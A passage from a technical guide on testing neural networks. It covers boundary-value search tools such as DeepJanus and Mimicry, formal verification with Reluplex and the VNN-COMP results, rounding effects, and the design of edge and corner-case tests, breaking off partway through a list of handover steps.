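PD(a, b) = d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b)

where P(a) and P(b) are the program's outputs. For the braking-distance network, both distances are simple differences, so the program derivative between 97 and 98 km/h is (71 − 53) / (98 − 97) = 18 metres per km/h. The physics formula for braking distance gives about 1.1.

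Many programs return text or other data that a tester cannot subtract, so the tester has to choose the distance functions. One of the team's examples, bytecount, turns a number of bytes into readable text. For its output distance, they used the difference in length between the two printed outputs:

| First input | Second input | Outputs | Output distance | Input distance | Program derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
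| 99,948 | 99,949 | 99.9 kB and 99.9 kB | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99,949 | 99,951 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99,949 | 99,950 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 999,949,999 | 999,950,000 | 999.9 MB and 1.0 GB | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The second and third pairs cross the same boundary, but the third has a higher derivative because its inputs are closer together. Searching for high derivatives therefore leads to the exact point of change.

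Both of the team's search strategies start at a random input. The simpler one compares this input with its immediate neighbours. The other, boundary crossing search, picks one component of the input and a direction, then takes increasingly large steps until the output changes more than it did at the start. It then repeatedly halves the gap until it reaches two neighbouring values. For example, if it starts from 13 February 2022 and moves backwards, it tries days 12, 10, 6 and −2. Day −2 gives an error, so the search works back to days 0 and 1. A clustering algorithm then groups similar pairs, so the tester only has to look at a few from each group.

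### What the search found in ordinary programs

The team examined four functions in detail and ran the search on 613 more from the core library of the programming language Julia. The search ran for 30 seconds per function and found at least one pair for about 76% of the public functions and 70% of the internal ones.

Some pairs were expected, such as the change from 999 bytes to 1.0 kB, but others were surprising. A body mass index function classified a person 1 cm tall as "underweight" at 0 kg and "severely obese" at 1 kg, which suggests that it needed limits on its inputs. Julia's max function gave an error when given −1 and certain very large numbers. Julia's developers replied that they did not find this unexpected, so the team clarified the documentation instead of changing the code.

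The number of pairs is a poor measure of success. In ten-minute runs on the date function, the simpler strategy found 4,352 pairs on average but covered only 5 of the 11 groups. Boundary crossing search found 897 pairs and covered 7.5 groups. None of the four functions had a formal specification, so the team could not be certain which pairs were faults.

### From class labels to class probabilities

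Dobslaw and Feldt (2024) applied the method to classifiers in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They set the output distance to 0 if two inputs get the same class and 1 otherwise. The search starts from two training examples of different classes and moves them together until they differ by less than a thousandth of each input's range. It keeps pairs that are far from other pairs, to cover more of the decision boundary. The method found boundary pairs on all seven data sets. The classifiers were decision trees, which choose a class through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about neural networks.

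When a classifier outputs class labels, a high program derivative is little indication of its quality. The label must change somewhere on the line between any two inputs that the classifier labels differently, and the derivative grows as the two inputs move closer together around that change, from 10 when they are 0.1 apart to 1,000 when they are 0.001 apart.

Class probabilities are more informative than labels. Suppose one version of the bank's network gives a 49% probability of approval at an income of €29,990 and 51% at €30,010, while another gives 10% and 90%. Both switch from "refuse" to "approve", so their labels are the same. If the output distance is the difference in probability, the derivative is 0.001 per euro for the first version and 0.04 for the second. Probabilities also reveal sharp changes within a class. A rise from 55% to 95% over the same €20 gives a derivative of 0.02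 per euro, although the label is "approve" both times.

In a standard network the probabilities change continuously, so the derivative approaches the slope of the output as the two inputs get closer together, instead of growing without limit. Probabilities also guide the search before the pair crosses a boundary, when a derivative computed from labels is still zero. For example, a fall from 80% to 70% indicates that the search is getting closer to a boundary.

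However, softmax can hide large changes in the scores it converts to probabilities. If the gap between two classes' scores grows from 10 to 20, the leading class's probability rises only from 99.995% to almost exactly 100%. A tester who has access to the scores can calculate their derivatives as well.

### How DeepJanus finds pairs on either side of failure

Images need a different kind of search, because changing pixels one at a time rarely produces another realistic image. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced a tool called DeepJanus. It looks for two similar inputs such that the network succeeds on one and fails on the other. They tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits and on one that steers a simulated car. It works as follows:

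1. Choose an input that the network handles correctly, such as an image of a 5, and describe it by a set of control points. For a digit, these points define the curves of the pen strokes. For a road, they define the centre line.
2. Make two copies and move a control point in one of them.
3. Run the network on both and score each result. For digits, the score is the confidence in the right digit minus the highest confidence in any other, so it is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. For the car, the score becomes negative if the car leaves its lane.
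4. Multiply the two scores. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.12, so the search continues. Scores of 0.1 and −0.05 give a negative product, which means that exactly one of the inputs fails.
5. Save the pairs with a negative product. If two saved pairs are very similar, keep the one whose two inputs are closer together.
6. Move more control points and repeat, favouring pairs that are close to failure, have similar inputs and are unlike those already saved. Replace some of the weakest pairs with new ones.

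Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on a well-trained and a poorly trained version of each network. For the car, they counted a road as valid if its curves met American highway guidelines, which require a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 mph. Only 1 of the 142 roads on which the well-trained network failed was valid, compared with 56 of 229 for the poorly trained one. This is good evidence that the pairs can expose bad training.

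The results for digits are less clear. One network read 99.11% of ordinary test images correctly, and the other read 84.34%. For each network, people looked at 90 of the DeepJanus images that it had misread. They recognised the original digit in 69 of the better network's images and 82 of the worse network's. Their average confidence in the digits they recognised was 0.46 for the better network's images and 1.52 for the worse network's, on a scale from −2 to 2. Most of the better network's failures were therefore real errors, though on difficult images.

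### How Mimicry approaches a chosen decision boundary

DeepJanus needs inputs described by control points, which is hard to do for photographs. The tool Sinvad avoids this problem by using a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers (a latent vector) into an image. Sinvad combines latent vectors and adds random noise to them, so it has little control over which image features change.

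Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, designed Mimicry to give the tester more control. Its generative model, StyleGAN, uses a latent vector with several layers. The first layers mostly affect shape, the middle ones texture and fine structure, and the last ones colour. To find an image on the boundary between two digits, Mimicry follows these steps:

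1. Generate an image of the starting class, such as a 5, and check that the classifier recognises it.
2. Take the classifier's second most likely answer, perhaps 6, as the target class and generate an image of a 6.
3. Mix the two latent vectors layer by layer, using w′ = κ · w₅ + (1 − κ) · w₆ with a separate weight κ for each layer. A weight of 0.8 for shape and 0.3 for colour gives an image with mostly the shape of the first and the colour of the second.
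4. Run the classifier on the new image and calculate |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are its confidences in the two classes. Confidences of 60% and 30% give 0.33, while 46% and 44% give 0.02.
5. Adjust the weights to bring this value closer to zero, while trying varied combinations of weights. If another class becomes the nearest rival, make it the new target.

### Mimicry's results on five image data sets

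Weissl and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and Sinvad on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and ten classes of ImageNet photographs. DeepJanus could run only on the first three. Each tool could run the classifier up to 15,000 times per image.

The evaluation measured closeness to the boundary as the distance between the classifier's confidences and an exact 50–50 split. Confidences of 52% and 48% are 0.03 from the boundary, while 90% and 10% are 0.57 from it. Mimicry's images were closest to the boundary on all five data sets. Its advantage was statistically significant over DeepJanus on all three data sets used to test both, and over Sinvad on every data set except MNIST (p = 0.28).

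The table also shows how often an image "escaped", meaning the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two predictions. The last three columns come from about 20 human assessors per data set, who counted an image as valid if they recognised any of the classes in it.

| Data set | Tool | Escaped | Valid | Original class recognised | Target class recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
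| MNIST | Mimicry | 0% | 96.5% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| | Sinvad | 1% | 79.0% | 36.0% | 26.8% |
| | DeepJanus | 2% | 83.0% | 69.0% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | Mimicry | 0% | 94.4% | 41.7% | 28.0% |
| | Sinvad | 5% | 75.7% | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| | DeepJanus | 13% | 81.6% | 26.6% | 20.7% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 1% | 86.5% | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| | Sinvad | 23% | 67.3% | 13.4% | 23.3% |
| | DeepJanus | 28% | 79.0% | 32.8% | 7.8% |
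| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0% | 80.3% | 47.0% | 8.9% |
| | Sinvad | 30% | 58.9% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 7% | 71.1% | 18.8% | 6.4% |
| | Sinvad | 59% | 70.7% | 24.3% | 6.4% |

Mimicry had the highest validity on every data set, but its lead over Sinvad on ImageNet was negligible. People also recognised the original class more often in Sinvad's images there. Weissl and colleagues explain that Sinvad mainly blurs a photograph, which leaves the object recognisable, while Mimicry can produce unfamiliar objects. They describe producing clear boundary images for high-resolution data as an open challenge.

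The assessors saw only ten images from each tool per data set, so small differences mean little. The comparison also gave the tools equal numbers of classifier runs, but Mimicry took between 17 and 53 times as long as Sinvad to complete them.

Later tools are designed more directly to find errors. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) introduces ARGUS, which mixes an image's latent features with those of images from other classes. LATTE, from *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), moves each image towards examples of several other classes. On five data sets and ten networks, LATTE exposed more faults and more varied behaviour than earlier tools of this kind, and many of its images stayed close to the originals. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses Mimicry's framework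 to study truncation, which keeps latent vectors closer to typical ones.

### When a decision boundary is a fault

Inputs near a decision boundary can be common. Karr, Bowen and colleagues (2022) studied a statistical classifier that matches short pieces of DNA to genomes in *Structure of Classifier Boundaries*. They counted an input as part of the boundary if the classifier gave a different answer for at least one neighbouring input. As much as 30% of all possible inputs met this definition, so a tester who reported every one as a fault would have an unmanageable list.

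The researchers who built these tools do not treat nearness as a fault either. Riccio and Tonella consider a network good enough if it begins to fail only on invalid inputs, such as roads too sharply curved to build. Dobslaw and Feldt let the tester decide whether a boundary is in the right place.

Getting closer to the boundary is also a different goal from finding more faults. In Mimicry's MNIST images, people recognised the original digit 46% of the time and the target digit 42% of the time. Both the classifier and the people were undecided about these images, so an even split may be the best possible answer. DeepJanus's images were further from the boundary, but people recognised the original digit far more often than the target, so a wrong answer from the classifier is much stronger evidence of a fault.

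A tester has to know that a generated input is valid and what the right answer is. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to judge images from five tools, including DeepJanus and Sinvad. Each tool had changed images until the classifier gave a different answer. On house numbers, people considered 90% of Sinvad's images valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. The rest had turned into other digits, so the classifier's new answer may have been correct. DeepJanus also kept the original digit in only 9% of its valid house-number images, compared with 93% on handwritten digits. It represents digits as pen-stroke curves, which describe handwriting much better than house numbers.

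Automatic checks can remove some invalid images but cannot replace human judgement. The two checks in the same study matched people's assessments 78% of the time on average, but they accepted every ImageNet image, including some from Sinvad that people could not recognise as anything. Neither checked whether the right answer had changed.

Searching for sudden changes also cannot find a change that should happen but does not. For example, it would miss the clinical networks' failure to predict higher risk when breathing was dangerously slow.

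### How the distance measure affects the results

A search can miss a serious jump if the tester chooses the wrong way to measure the difference between outputs. If the tester compares the lengths of printed outputs, braking distances of 55 and 95 metres look identical because both have two digits, while 99 and 100 metres look different. Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto acknowledge this weakness in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*. When they tested bytecount, their search detected a position number in an error message changing from 9 to 10, but not from 7 to 8. They chose text length because it is fast, and suggest using slower, more precise measures later to sort the pairs the search finds.

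The input distance matters just as much when inputs have different units. Suppose two loan applicants differ by 10 years in age and €1,000 in income. If the tester uses the straight-line distance on the raw numbers, the applicants are 1,000.05 apart, and the age difference barely affects the result. If the tester first divides each difference by the width of its range (47 years and, say, €100,000), the age difference becomes about 21 times as large as the income difference. The same pair can therefore rank high or low in the search, depending on how the differences are scaled.

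The pixel distance between two images can differ greatly from the difference people see. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values but not its meaning, while one short pen stroke can turn a 5 into a 6. In the DeepJanus study, Riccio and Tonella used established distance measures and found that their conclusions held when they compared the images with a different reference digit. This gives some support to their choice of reference, but does not show that another distance measure would give the same results.

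## Proving output limits over a whole input region

Like searches for sudden changes, edge tests cannot prove that a network has no bad outputs. Take this network with three ReLU units:

g(x) = 10 · ReLU(x − 0.2) − 20 · ReLU(x − 0.25) + 10 · ReLU(x − 0.3)

Suppose a network's input runs from 0 to 1 and its output must not exceed 0.4. The output is 0 up to x = 0.2, rises linearly to 0.5 at x = 0.25, falls linearly to 0 at x = 0.3 and stays there. Edge tests at −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.99, 1 and 1.01 all give 0, and so does a nominal value of 0.5. The network passes all these tests but exceeds the limit between x = 0.24 and x = 0.26.

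A hundred random inputs would miss that stretch about 13% of the time. If the weights were 100 times as large and the kinks 100 times as close together, the peak would be just as high, but a hundred random inputs would miss it 98% of the time.

To rule out such a peak, a tester has to prove that no input in the region produces one. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes a methodology for this, called formal verification. The tester describes the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a formula and applies a method that ends in a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement) or an inconclusive result. Ordinary tests can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

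### When the edges are enough

If an output always rises or always falls with each input, its highest and lowest values over a region lie at the region's corners. Suppose a braking-distance network takes speed and road friction, and its output rises with speed and falls with friction. The longest distance then occurs at the highest speed and lowest friction, and the shortest at the lowest speed and highest friction. These two corner-case tests give the limits for the whole region. An edge test at the highest speed with nominal friction would underestimate the longest distance.

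A few tests cannot establish that the output always rises or always falls, so the tester has to prove it. Developers can also build a network whose output cannot fall when an input rises, by using no negative weights and only activation functions that never decrease. The output of g can come back down because g has a weight of −20.

Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, found another case in which it is enough to check the boundary of the input region, meaning all the points where at least one input is at its limit. Their method works if the network is a homeomorphism, a continuous function that never gives two inputs the same output and whose inverse is also continuous. Such a function maps the boundary of the region to the boundary of the set of outputs, and the interior of the region to the interior of that set. If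 all the outputs from the boundary are acceptable, and the set of acceptable outputs has no holes, then every output from the region is acceptable.

Some networks are homeomorphisms by design, including invertible residual networks and neural ODEs, which transform their inputs by following a differential equation. But a homeomorphism needs as many outputs as inputs, which rules out a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 10 classes. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023), by the same team, therefore uses a weaker property, which is that the network is an open map. An open map is a function that turns every open set (one that contains none of its own boundary points) into an open set. This means that small changes to an input inside the region can move the output in any direction, so an output at the edge of the set of outputs must come from an input on the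 region's boundary.

A network is an open map if no layer has more units than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank (no row is a combination of the others), and the activation functions are continuous and always rise, as tanh and sigmoid do. Ordinary ReLU fails the last condition because it is flat below zero. Many networks also fail the first because they widen after the input, as g does from one input to three units.

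The network g has neither property. It outputs 0.2 at both x = 0.22 and x = 0.28, so it is not a homeomorphism. At x = 0.25, a small change in either direction can only lower the output, so it is not an open map either. For a network with one input and one output, both properties mean that the output always rises or always falls as the input increases.

The method can save a lot of work when it applies. Liang and colleagues tested it on a tanh network with two inputs and two outputs. They needed 10,000 small squares to prove the outputs safe by covering the whole input region, but only 400 short segments by covering its four sides. They also tried a network that was not a homeomorphism over its whole region. They divided the region into 40,000 squares, found 31,473 on which the network behaved like one, and left out most of these, so the proof needed only 9,071 squares.

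The saving shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With 100 divisions per input, the boundary has 4% as many cells as the whole region for two inputs, but 40% as many for 20 inputs. Edge tests also sample the boundary very thinly, including only one point on each side of a square region.

### Combining a grid of tests with a slope limit

For most networks, a proof has to cover the interior as well. The simplest way is to run tests on a regular grid and combine them with a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output changes by at most K per unit of input (K is called a Lipschitz constant) and the test points are h apart, then

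true maximum ≤ highest sampled output + K · h / 2

because no input is further than h/2 from a test point. The slope of g is never steeper than 10, so a spacing of 0.01 adds 0.05. That grid includes x = 0.25, where the output is 0.5, so the tester finds the violation and also knows that no output exceeds 0.55.

With a spacing of 0.1, all eleven outputs are 0, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.5, so the result is inconclusive and the tester has to add points. If the output limit had been 0.6, the same eleven tests would have proved that the network met it.

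The tester has to calculate the slope limit from the weights, since the steepest slope seen in tests may not be the steepest possible. A quick estimate for g is the sum of the sizes of its weights, 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. This limit is safe but four times too high, because it ignores how the terms cancel, and it raises the margin from 0.05 to 0.2. Estimates like this usually become looser with every layer.

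A US patent from 2002, Zakrzewski's *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, uses this approach for a network with one hidden layer that replaces a look-up table. For example, the table might give the amount of fuel in an aircraft's tank from three numbers that describe the plane of the fuel's surface. The tester follows these steps:

1. Divide the input range into small boxes.
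2. Run the network at the corners of every box.
3. Calculate a slope limit from the weights.
4. For each box, take the average of the corner outputs and add a margin that depends on the slope limit and the size of the box.
5. Use the highest result as the upper limit for the whole range. If it is too loose, repeat with smaller boxes.

The lower limit works the same way. Software clips any input outside the range, so the limits hold for outliers too.

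Zakrzewski also calculates the largest possible difference between the network and the table. This avoids the oracle problem, because the table supplies an expected answer for every input. The calculation requires a limit on how fast the slope changes. Tanh has such a limit, but ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at the kink. The patent extends the method to networks that estimate fuel from noisy sensors, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the computer model of the tank and sensors is.

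As with testing every combination, the number of points limits this approach to networks with few inputs. With 100 values for each of four inputs, a network as fast as VerticalCAS would need about 77 minutes.

### Interval bounds

Interval bounds follow a whole range of inputs through the network at once. When x runs from 0 to 1, the three ReLU units in g produce values from 0 to 0.8, 0 to 0.75 and 0 to 0.7. The highest conceivable output combines the largest values of the two units that g adds with the smallest value of the unit it subtracts:

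10 · 0.8 − 20 · 0 + 10 · 0.7 = 15

The lowest is −20 · 0.75 = −15. The bounds of −15 and 15 are correct but useless, because the true outputs only run from 0 to 0.5. The bounds are loose because the calculation treats the units as independent. To reach 15, x would have to be 1 in two of the units and at most 0.25 in the other. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer, which Liang and colleagues call the wrapping effect.

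Splitting the range into equal parts and calculating bounds for each part gives much better results:

| Number of parts | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | 15 |
| 10 | −2 | 2 |
| 100 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| True range | 0 | 0.5 |

By dividing the input region into 100 parts, the tester can prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. With 1,000 parts, the lower bound on the output between x = 0.249 and x = 0.25 is 0.49, so every input in that interval produces an output above the original limit of 0.4.

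Splitting the whole region into equal parts wastes effort where the bounds are already tight. Between x = 0 and x = 0.2, for example, the bounds are exactly 0 without any splitting. A method called branch and bound therefore splits only the parts whose bounds are still too loose to show whether the output stays within its limit.

Linear bounds reduce the looseness itself by keeping track of how each unit depends on x. Between x = 0.3 and x = 1, interval bounds give −14 to 14. But all three units are active there, and adding up their formulas gives

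10(x − 0.2) − 20(x − 0.25) + 10(x − 0.3) = 0

so linear bounds are exact without further splitting. When a unit could be either zero or active, the method encloses its output between two straight lines, which brings back some looseness but usually much less.

### Exact solving

An exact solver splits the input region at the kinks into pieces. Within each piece, every ReLU unit stays either off (zero) or on, so the network is linear. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising linear formulas under linear constraints, can then determine whether any input in the piece breaks the limit. In the piece where one unit is on and the other two are off, g(x) = 10x − 2, which exceeds a limit of 0.4 when x is above 0.24. The solver might return x = 0.245 as a counterexample. For a limit of 0.6, it would find no counterexample in any piece, which would prove that the limit holds over the whole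 region.

Three units have eight combinations of on and off, only four of which can occur in g, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking such requirements on ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of "on" and "off" units. It extends the simplex method for linear programming by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily be inconsistent. The algorithm first corrects variables that are outside their bounds, then repairs the inconsistencies. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing that unit five times. Throughout, it tightens the bounds on every unit, which can show that a unit is always on or always off. Often, splitting about 10% of the units was enough for the bounds to determine the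 rest.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the others, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, solved three.

### A proof for aircraft collision avoidance

The main application in the same paper was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises left and right turns. Its designers wanted to replace a look-up table of more than 2 GB with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

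Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) to be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is distant and much slower than the pilot's own aircraft:

| Input | Full range | Region for property 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (ft) | 0 to 60,760 | At least 55,947.691 |
| Direction to intruder | All angles | All angles |
| Intruder's relative heading | All angles | All angles |
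| Own speed (ft/s) | 100 to 1,200 | At least 1,145 |
| Intruder's speed (ft/s) | 0 to 1,200 | At most 60 |

Three of the inputs are near their limits at the same time, so the whole region consists of corner cases. It makes up only about 0.02% of the volume of the full input range, but no finite set of tests could cover it without a further argument, such as a limit on how steeply the output can change.

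Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total and needed 1.5 million splits.

A limit on one score is a fairly weak requirement. Property 2 covers the same region and requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score of the five. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks it applied to. A network can therefore keep the score below 1,500 and still rank "clear of conflict" last when a slow aircraft is more than nine nautical miles away. The counterexamples were correct, but people still had to decide whether the requirement was the right one. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

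### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Verification has become much faster since 2017. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools.

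The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu tasks, among them property 1 on all 45 networks, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved every task, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, PyRAT, took under three seconds to prove each of the first 45 tasks on the list, which are probably those for property 1, whereas Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per proof.

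The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Its results on six of the benchmarks show how little the number of parameters (weights and biases) says about difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
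| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The size of the input region matters at least as much. In the vision transformer tasks, each pixel can change by only 1/255 of its range, so each proof covers one photograph and near-identical copies of it. The VGG16 tasks also concern small changes to particular photographs. None of these results comes close to a proof for every photograph a camera might take. The vision transformer result of 123 out of 200 does understate what the tool can do, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed the tasks that a simpler method could easily prove.

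Proofs over a whole input range would complement edge tests, but they come from networks with few inputs. The cersyve tasks cover every state a controller can be in, and the lattice tasks cover every pair of inputs between −2 and 2. A tester can reasonably hope for a proof over the full range for a network with four or five inputs, such as VerticalCAS.

α,β-CROWN also solved all 194 tasks in a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming. Some of these required the output to rise whenever the input rises. A tester who has such a proof for every input can rely on the corners of the region alone.

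Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did this once, while the worst tool, which had a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, did it 955 times. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, but nearly all tasks with known counterexamples had been filtered out, so the benchmark was unlikely to reveal a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. When safety depends on a proof, it makes sense to run a second, independently written verifier.

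Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and then searches for the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the requirement holds. Its developer acknowledges that such a report is not a proof, so a tester should treat it as the result of a thorough search.

### Proofs in real arithmetic and networks in floating point

Many verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers with unlimited precision, but the deployed network rounds its results and so computes a slightly different function. In real arithmetic, g never falls below 0. At x = 0.9, its three terms are 7, −13 and 6, which sum to 0. In half precision, with rounding after every step, the last term becomes 5.996 and the output is −0.0039. A correct proof that g is never negative in real arithmetic therefore doesn't hold for the deployed network.

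The order of the additions also affects the output. If the program adds the two positive terms first, their sum of 12.996 rounds to 13 and the output is exactly 0. The same weights can therefore pass on one device and fail on another that adds the terms in a different order.

This caused a problem for VNN-COMP. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount. One tool could then correctly prove a requirement while another earned points for a "counterexample" just outside the region. In 2026, the input had to be inside the region with no tolerance, and the organisers ran every counterexample on the same version of the same software. If the output broke the requirement only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools for claiming a proof. Ladner and colleagues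 concede that borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computation.

Rounding also affects the verifier's calculations. Reluplex used 64-bit numbers, checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee they are correct. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

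To allow for rounding in the deployed system, testers usually prove a stricter limit than the one required. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.01, a proof that the real-number output stays below 0.59 guarantees that the deployed output stays below 0.6. The 0.01 must be calculated for the whole region, since a comparison at a few test points could miss the worst case. A tester should also run every counterexample on the deployed system to see whether the failure occurs there.

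Real numbers have no largest value, so a proof in real arithmetic does not exclude overflow. Interval bounds can help exclude it, even when they are too loose for anything else. For inputs from 0 to 1, every value inside g, including the partial sums, stays between −15 and 15. This is well within the limits of half precision, so g cannot overflow.

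## Using edge results to design corner-case tests

For many networks, a proof over the whole input region is infeasible, and edge tests cannot show how extreme values interact. Corner-case tests can, but there are usually too many combinations to try them all. Testers can start from the edge results when choosing which combinations to test, but it is a mistake to combine only the inputs that caused problems on their own.

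### Inputs that pass alone and fail together

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a single ReLU unit:

h(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1.6)

Suppose the output must not exceed 0.3 and both inputs have a nominal value of 0.5. With x at its maximum and y at 0.5, the unit receives 1 + 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, so the output is 0. Every other edge test also gives 0, including those just outside the input limits. But with both inputs at their maximum, the output is 0.4, which exceeds the allowed 0.3.

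The edge-test records don't reveal this, because every output is 0 and every test passes by the same margin of 0.3. A tester who dropped the inputs that passed would have none left to combine. Random tests would probably not help either. The output exceeds 0.3 only where x + y is above 1.9, a triangle that covers 0.5% of the square, so a set of 100 random inputs would have a 61% chance of missing it.

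Repeating the edge tests around a second nominal point can help. With y at 0.8, raising x to 1 gives an output of 0.2, which still passes but leaves a margin of only 0.1. A tester with access to the network's internals can also record the value passed to the ReLU, which is −0.6 at the nominal point and −0.1 when either input is at its maximum. Raising each input to its maximum adds 0.5, so raising both should give −0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4. This prediction is exact only because the network has a single unit. In a larger network, it is at best a hint about which combinations to try first.

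Two inputs can also cancel each other out. The network ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(y − 0.5) gives 0.5 when only x is at its maximum, but 0 when both inputs are. With the same limit of 0.3, the edge test fails and the corner-case test passes, so a tester needs both.

### Competing definitions of edge and corner cases

Published definitions of edge and corner cases disagree. DIN SAE SPEC 91381, which defines terms for testing automated vehicles, bases both on difficulty. An edge case has extreme values that challenge the system, while a corner case combines values that the system could handle separately but has trouble with together.

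The British Standards Institution (BSI) used similar wording for corner cases in January 2020 and replaced it that June. The current version of BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more independent values, whether or not it is difficult for the system. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value.

EASA also defines edge and corner cases by rarity, but measures rarity separately for each parameter. An edge case has a value that is rare in the distribution of one ODD parameter. A corner case involves at least two parameters and has a rare value for each.

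Suppose a 24-year-old who earns €90,000 applies for a loan, and the bank's network gives the wrong output. The bank's data contain plenty of 24-year-olds and plenty of people who earn €90,000, but no 24-year-old with that income.

| Definition | Requirement for a corner case | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| DIN SAE SPEC 91381 | Values that are manageable separately but hard together | Corner case |
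| BSI, corner-case entry | A rare but plausible combination of values | Corner case |
| BSI, note in the edge-case entry | A combination of rare but plausible values | Not a corner case |
| EASA | A rare value on each of at least two parameters | Not a corner case |

One of BSI's two entries requires the combination of values to be rare, while the other requires each value to be rare. Under EASA's definitions, the applicant is "nominal", the same category as a 40-year-old on €30,000.

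Extreme values can also be common. A completely black pixel is at the limit of its range but is common in photographs. A definition based on difficulty depends on the network. If the developers retrain the network and it then handles the 24-year-old correctly, that applicant stops being a corner case under DIN SAE SPEC 91381, even though the applicant has not changed.

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warn in *MLEAP*, a research report for EASA, that EASA's use of these terms can differ from that of ISO/IEC standards. A test report should therefore define them. It also makes sense to draw up two lists of tests, one for combinations of extreme values and one for rare combinations of ordinary values. Edge tests can guide only the first list, because a rare combination such as the 24-year-old on €90,000 is not near any input limit.

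The tester needs the data for the second list. With two inputs, a grid of ages and incomes will show which cells are empty. For larger problems, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes an "affinity" score that measures how well the recorded data support a given input. Low scores point to gaps in the data and can help the tester choose test cases.

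### From edge-test records to corner-case tests

The handover from edge tests to corner-case tests has eight steps:

1. Collect the edge-test records for the current versions of the network and the preprocessing code. Results from an older network may no longer apply.
2. Fix any faults in the preprocessing and repeat the affected edge tests. If the code clips 130 km/h to 120, every corner-case test at 130 will really be a test at 120.
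3. Keep the values that still fail and those that pass with a small margin. There is no standard threshold, but an output above 80% of its limit is a reasonable place to start.
4. Add the minimum and maximum of every other input, even if the edge tests there gave no trouble.
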